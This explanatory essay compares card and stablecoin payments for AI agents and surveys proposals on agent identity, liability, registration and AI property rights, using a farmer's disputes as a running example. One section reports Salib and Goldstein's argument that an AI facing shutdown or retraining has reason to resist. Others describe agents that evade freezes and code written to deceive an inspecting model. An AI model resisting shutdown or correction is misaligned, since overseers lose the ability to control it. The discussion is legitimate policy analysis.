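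If the farmer bought her $400 pump this way and it arrived broken, she could dispute the charge under her card's usual rules. An x402 payment gives her no such protection. The shop doesn't need new payment equipment, although OpenAI notes that websites have to stop accidentally blocking agents and fraud systems have to recognise agents' purchases. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that some retailers block agents on purpose. A stablecoin wouldn't help with those retailers, because their websites would still block the agent.

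The approval step makes ChatGPT Wallet impractical for three-cent readings, because a user would have to scan a fingerprint 500 times for an agent to spend $15. But OpenAI chose that safeguard for the launch, which covers only US subscribers to its Pro plan, and Steele reports that the company eventually wants agents to have more control. Card networks are also preparing for purchases by agents. American Express has a programme for them called Agentic Commerce Experiences, and ChatGPT Wallet is the first product to connect to it.

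Visa and Mastercard are also backing the rival route. Vaughn reports in *The x402 Foundation Has 17 Premier Members and 75 Million Transactions* that both are among the leading members of the foundation that now governs x402, along with the payment company Stripe. Membership costs a payment company little and helps it prepare for a market that may never become large, so it is weak evidence that agents need stablecoins. It does suggest that the existing networks expect to carry agents' payments whichever method wins.

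### Where each route fits

Cards suit ordinary purchases such as a pump, a flight or a hotel room. Card fees are a small share of the price, and the right to dispute a charge is valuable because things can go wrong after payment. The seller usually accepts cards already. An agent can make these purchases with permission to spend its owner's money, so it has little use for money of its own.

Tiny payments don't always favour stablecoins, because a supplier can combine them into one bill. If the farmer's agent takes 10,000 readings from one supplier in a month, the supplier can send a single bill for $300, and the card fee per reading becomes trivial. Many businesses already pay on account for access to AI models, the largest category of x402 spending that Chainalysis found. Stablecoins have a much clearer advantage if the agent buys those readings from 10,000 different sellers, since it would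 otherwise need 10,000 accounts or 10,000 card charges. A marketplace could collect the money and pay the sellers, but they would have to join it and accept its terms.

Crypto can also suit larger payments between strangers, if the seller can't take cards or fears that the buyer will reverse the charge. The farmer would then want her smart contract as well, because x402 alone wouldn't protect her.

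In both cases, agents don't need a currency separate from the one people use. USDC is a claim on dollars, and its issuer, Circle, keeps the reserves behind it in banks and government debt. Agents that pay with USDC don't need their own bank accounts, but their money still depends on banks and on Circle, which can freeze the coins in a wallet.

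## Identity, property and responsibility for AI agents

If Circle froze the coins in the wallet of the farmer's agent, the farmer would complain, because the money is hers. Ownership is less clear when an agent earns the money, or when nobody knows who runs the agent. Potts and his RMIT colleagues appear to have written little about either problem, so their argument is less developed here than on contracts or money. Their theory covers property in general, because it treats blockchains as a new way to record who owns what. But the 2023 "chaotic robots" paper, as Future Campus summarised it, is about restricting what a model can do.

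Potts expects a digital society to have "new types of contracting, property, and organisations" (RMIT, *Meet the team*). He and Justin Banon, who founded the crypto company Boson Protocol, gave a keynote at an Ethereum conference, *How Web3 and RWAs Unlock Exponential Wealth via a Computable Economy* (Banon and Potts, 2024). They proposed representing physical assets as blockchain tokens, so that trade in the assets would become as reliable and programmable as trade in coins. Boson Protocol's page *The Boson Metasystem* adds that AI agents would trade these tokens alongside humans. A token for a tractor is useful to an agent's owner only if a court would treat the token's holder as the tractor's owner, which a blockchain can't determine.

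### An agent without a sponsor

Minghui Xu, a researcher at Shandong University in China, makes a fuller version of the argument in *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026). Xu wants agents to trade as economic peers of humans, without needing a person to hold the bank account or sign the contract, as they do now. Xu argues that this requirement keeps agents in the role of tools, and that people could not supervise millions of agents by hand.

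In Xu's design, an agent creates its private key when it starts running, together with a public key that others use to check its signatures. It then publishes an identity document with claims about itself, such as which model it runs. No authority issues the document, so Xu relies on reputation to give other traders a reason to believe it. Each job adds to the agent's blockchain score for that kind of work, so a good record in checking code wouldn't count towards creative writing. An agent with no money could pledge its score as collateral for a loan.

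Reputation makes poor collateral because a lender can't sell it after a default to recover the loan, as it could with a house. The threat of losing a reputation may still deter default, but only if the agent expects to keep trading under the same identity, and an agent can start a new identity by making new keys for free.

Xu considers three ways to pay for the harm an agent causes. A human sponsor could be liable, an insurer could cover the agent, or the agent could put up its own cryptocurrency as a stake. Xu recommends starting with sponsors and gradually moving to insurance and stakes, because liable sponsors would keep tight control of their agents. Many people dealing with those agents would welcome that control. The design was meant to remove the human sponsor, but under this plan it would still need one, at least at first.

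Xu also says the identity layer makes an agent "a distinct legal and digital entity". A pair of keys may be enough to give an agent a digital identity, but it becomes a legal entity only if the law recognises it as one.

### Keys, ownership and personhood

The case of an AI agent called Terminal of Truths shows how easily people confuse these ideas. In 2024 it had an account on X and a crypto wallet, and an anonymous developer sent it millions of units of a joke token called $GOAT. The agent promoted the token, the price rose sharply, and the agent's holdings passed $1 million. Fodouop and Ndiaye (2025), in *The AI Agent Revolution in Crypto*, call it the first AI agent millionaire, but in the next sentence they attribute the gains to "an AI agent or its owner".

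Whoever can sign with a wallet's private key controls the wallet. Ownership is a legal right, and it can survive a loss of control. If a thief copies the key and moves the tokens, a court can still order him to return them. Legal personhood is the capacity to hold such rights, which a company has and an AI agent does not. So the fortune presumably belonged to a person or company, even if the agent could spend it freely.

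In *Robert Sams on the future of crypto (from my email)*, a message published on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, Sams (2023) traces the confusion to the phrase "autonomous agent", which can mean a system that acts for someone else or one that acts for itself. Sams finds it hard to see how an AI could act for itself without being able to own property.

Holding a key doesn't make an agent independent in practice either. A wallet lets an agent pay without human approval, but whoever runs its servers can still shut it down, as Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey from the research initiative IC3. They call this automation and distinguish it from autonomy. The survey's first author, Sarah Allen, is not part of the RMIT group.

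A wallet is also safe only as long as nobody can feasibly work out its private key from its public key. A large enough quantum computer could do that for the signatures that Bitcoin and Ethereum have relied on. The US standards agency NIST has published signature standards designed to withstand such machines, but they protect a wallet only if its blockchain adopts them. If someone did work out a wallet's private key, the network would accept that person's transfers as genuine, and the owner's only recourse would be a legal claim.

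### A $10,000 dispute

Suppose the farmer orders a satellite image a day for 100 days from a stranger's agent. She pays $10,000 in advance to get a discounted price of $100 a day. The images stop after ten days. The agent's wallet still holds her $10,000, and she wants $9,000 of it back. Before she paid, the agent had locked a separate $3,000 deposit in a smart contract that pays her the deposit if an oracle reports that the images have stopped.

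| What the farmer wants | What the blockchain can do | What else she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that she paid | Show $10,000 moving from her wallet to the agent's | Evidence of who runs the agent's wallet |
| Proof that the images stopped | Show what the oracle reported | Her own files and messages, if the seller disputes the report |
| The $3,000 deposit | Pay her automatically after the report | Nothing |
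| The other $6,000 | Nothing, unless someone signs a refund with the agent's key | A court order and somebody who can carry it out |

If a known company runs the agent, a judge can order the company to pay the $6,000, even if the agent's wallet is empty, and can take the money from the company's bank account if it refuses. If nobody knows who runs the agent, she might still get a court to order Circle to freeze the coins, or an exchange to reveal a customer's name. Those orders work because Circle and the exchange are known companies.

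A larger deposit would leave less for the court to do. Suppose the agent gains $9,000 by breaking the deal, and the oracle catches nine breaches in ten. To deter an agent that cares only about money, 90% of the deposit has to exceed $9,000, so the deposit must be more than $10,000. At 5% annual interest, locking up $10,000 for 100 days costs about $137, which is tolerable on an order of this size, but finding the money is harder. A seller with fifty such customers would need half a million dollars in deposits, whereas an established company can make the same promises without setting anything aside, because its customers know that a court can reach its other assets.

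Deterrence also assumes that agents respond to losses as people do. Fodouop and Ndiaye doubt this, because people predictably fear losing money, reputation or freedom, but nobody can yet be sure that an AI agent will follow the incentives set for it. The deposit would still compensate the farmer even if it didn't deter the agent.

### Finding someone to hold responsible

When a known business runs the agent, existing law often settles who is responsible. The law firm Mallesons advises that organisations in Australia will in many cases be liable for what their AI agents do, under consumer, contract, privacy and negligence law. The farmer could sue such a business much as she could if one of its employees had let her down.

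Other cases fit the law badly. Many fraud claims require proof of intent, and Fodouop and Ndiaye argue that AI agents have no intent in the legal sense. Agents can also create further agents, so it may become very hard to trace the one at fault back to a person the farmer could sue. Fodouop and Ndiaye want regulators to start by developing ways to identify agents and the people who deploy them, without destroying the privacy that blockchain users value.

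In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) turns the idea into a registration system. He argues that the law can't work unless someone can identify a responsible actor, trace what caused the harm and establish who authorised the agent. Where money or serious risk is involved, there must also be funds to pay a claim. Basic registration would give each agent a unique identifier. Standard registration would add legal protections, including limited liability as an incentive to join. Courts could remove that limit as a safeguard. For full registration, the applicant would post a bond through a smart contract and adopt a Ricardian contract (a legal agreement that software can also read) for settling disputes.

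If the seller were fully registered, the farmer could trace its identifier, claim against its bond and use an agreed process to settle the dispute. Werbach would keep the register on a blockchain, which fits the RMIT view of blockchains as ledgers that no central body has to run. But the bond would cover losses only up to its value, and limited liability would make it harder to recover the rest from the owner.

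In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) think that we need to identify the AI that acted as well as the human responsible for it. They imagine someone asking an AI assistant to speed up a home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home has been using a defence contractor's network. By then some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one decided to use the network. A blockchain key wouldn't necessarily identify it, since several agents can share a key and one agent can hold many.

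Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which ties an AI's act to a human, from "thick" identity, which picks out a lasting AI actor with stable goals. If a penalty falls on the wrong AI, the one that caused the harm has no reason to change. They propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", that identifiable humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and the law would recognise an act as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate. An AI in charge would have a reason to share control only with AIs that shared its goals, since others might spend the company's money on something else. Arbel and colleagues expect each A-corp to settle over time into a single actor that responds to penalties.

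That prediction is untested, and it assumes that agents will care about keeping resources. The legal changes would need new legislation because company law in Delaware, for example, requires directors to be natural persons. Arbel and colleagues also think that voluntary adoption won't be enough, whereas Werbach hopes his incentives will work without a government mandate. The farmer's case gives some support to both views. An honest seller might register to gain limited liability, but a dishonest one has good reason not to, unless buyers refuse to deal with unregistered agents.

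An article in Harvard's JOLT Digest warns that central registries would leave agents dependent on a few gatekeepers, and recommends instead credentials that an agent can carry between systems. Berg, Davidson and Potts would probably sympathise, given their distrust of regulators with discretion. Putting the register on a blockchain would stop any one company from quietly deleting a rival's entry. The oracle problem would remain, because someone would still have to check that the person named in an entry exists and runs the agent.

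### Whether an AI should own property itself

All these proposals still have a human or a human-owned company behind the AI agent. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, go further and argue that AI systems themselves should be able to own property, make contracts and sue for harm done to them. Their argument is about artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It is based on human safety and doesn't depend on whether the systems are conscious.

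Today an AI system is the property of the company that made it. If its goals differ from the company's, the company has good reason to switch it off or retrain it, and the system has a reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

Some invented scores show how trade could change the outcome. If both sides stay peaceful, each scores 3. If only one attacks, it scores 4 and its victim 0, and if both attack, each scores 1. Each side scores more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and score 1. Now suppose that peace also allows trade that adds 5 to each side's score. If both stay peaceful, each now scores 8, while attacking a peaceful side still scores only 4. Attacking is still the best response to an attack, so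 trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it.

Salib and Goldstein argue that promising not to switch an AI off would be less effective than making contracts with it, because humans could not credibly commit to keeping that promise as AI systems became more capable. A contract that trades computing time for a medical discovery is small enough for a court to enforce, and thousands of such deals would give both sides something to lose. The AI would also need property rights, or someone could simply take what it had earned.

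This is close to the RMIT group's belief that institutions make cooperation possible among parties that don't trust each other. Smart contracts could enforce some of these bargains before any legislature acted. But they could not protect the AI from its owner, who would still have the legal right to shut it down and claim whatever was in its wallet. Trade also prevents conflict only while humans have something of value to offer the AI. Salib and Goldstein expect this to last longer than many people think, because even an AI that is better than humans at everything may gain by leaving its less valuable tasks to them.

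None of this is a strong reason to give property rights to the agent that sold the farmer her images. If the agent became the only party liable, she could recover no more than it owned, and its operator might escape responsibility. However, *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies can separate. For instance, a legislature could let courts penalise an agent without giving it any of a person's rights.

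### Agents that nobody can stop

The features that let an agent trade without permission also make it hard to stop. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2026) contrasts blockchains with banks, which can monitor payments, halt them and freeze accounts. On a public blockchain, no single party normally has those powers, and an address does not reveal who is behind it. Smart contracts let strangers deal without trusting each other, which also helps people with harmful plans find partners. The protection from arbitrary interference that an honest seller gains also shields a dishonest seller from the farmer.

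Sarah Allen and colleagues raise a similar objection about liability. A conventional platform can suspend a misbehaving agent or reverse a fraudulent payment, but a decentralised system may have no operator to do either. An agent's bad reputation doesn't protect its first victim. Financial regulation mostly applies to people and companies operating a service, so if no human directs an agent's transactions, it is unclear whom the authorities could pursue. The two works are not independent, since Ari Juels co-wrote one and co-edited the other. He is also chief scientist at Chainlink Labs, an oracle company, so he has little commercial reason to exaggerate the dangers of crypto.

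Courts have already dealt with a version of this problem in the case of Tornado Cash, a service built on smart contracts that makes payments harder to trace. The US Treasury had sanctioned it, but in 2024 a federal appeals court held that the service's unchangeable contracts were not the "property" of any foreign person or entity, so the Treasury could not sanction them, as Fodouop and Ndiaye explain. Prosecutors have instead pursued people involved with the service, arguing that maintaining it meant running a regulated business. An autonomous agent may have no one maintaining it for prosecutors to pursue.

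In practice, agents are easier to reach than this suggests. Marino and Juels acknowledge that public records can help investigators trace payments, that exchanges often know who their customers are, and that issuers of the main stablecoins can freeze funds. If USDC does settle nearly 99% of agent payments, as Daodu reported, Circle could freeze most of the money that agents use. That should reassure the farmer, but it weakens the case for agents having money that no company controls. The controls that would help someone recover her $6,000 also limit the ability of the seller's agent to trade without permission.

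In the IC3 survey, Sarah Allen and colleagues also argue for crypto tools as safeguards. Much of human business relies on unwritten rules, which AI agents follow less dependably than people do, so they see value in explicit rules that make bad behaviour impossible or costly. They suggest spending caps, along with circuit breakers that suspend an agent's permissions when its spending suddenly changes. Unlike a lawsuit afterwards, the suspension could come before most of the money was gone.

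They are more doubtful about public registers of agents' skills and past work. A blockchain can preserve false claims as well as true ones, and the usual remedy is to have a trusted authority check them. One alternative is to have an AI model inspect an agent's private code inside protected hardware. The hardware then certifies that the agent is running the code the model inspected. Buyers would get an assessment without seeing the code, but it is an open question whether the model could detect code written to deceive it.

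A system can verify who owns an agent without publishing the owner's name. Sarah Allen and colleagues note that a zero-knowledge proof could show that an agent is on an approved list without revealing which entry it is. If the list included only agents with verified owners, the farmer could refuse to deal with any others. The list's operator would have to check each owner's identity before adding the agent, much as a bank does before opening an account, but could keep the names private unless a court asked for them.
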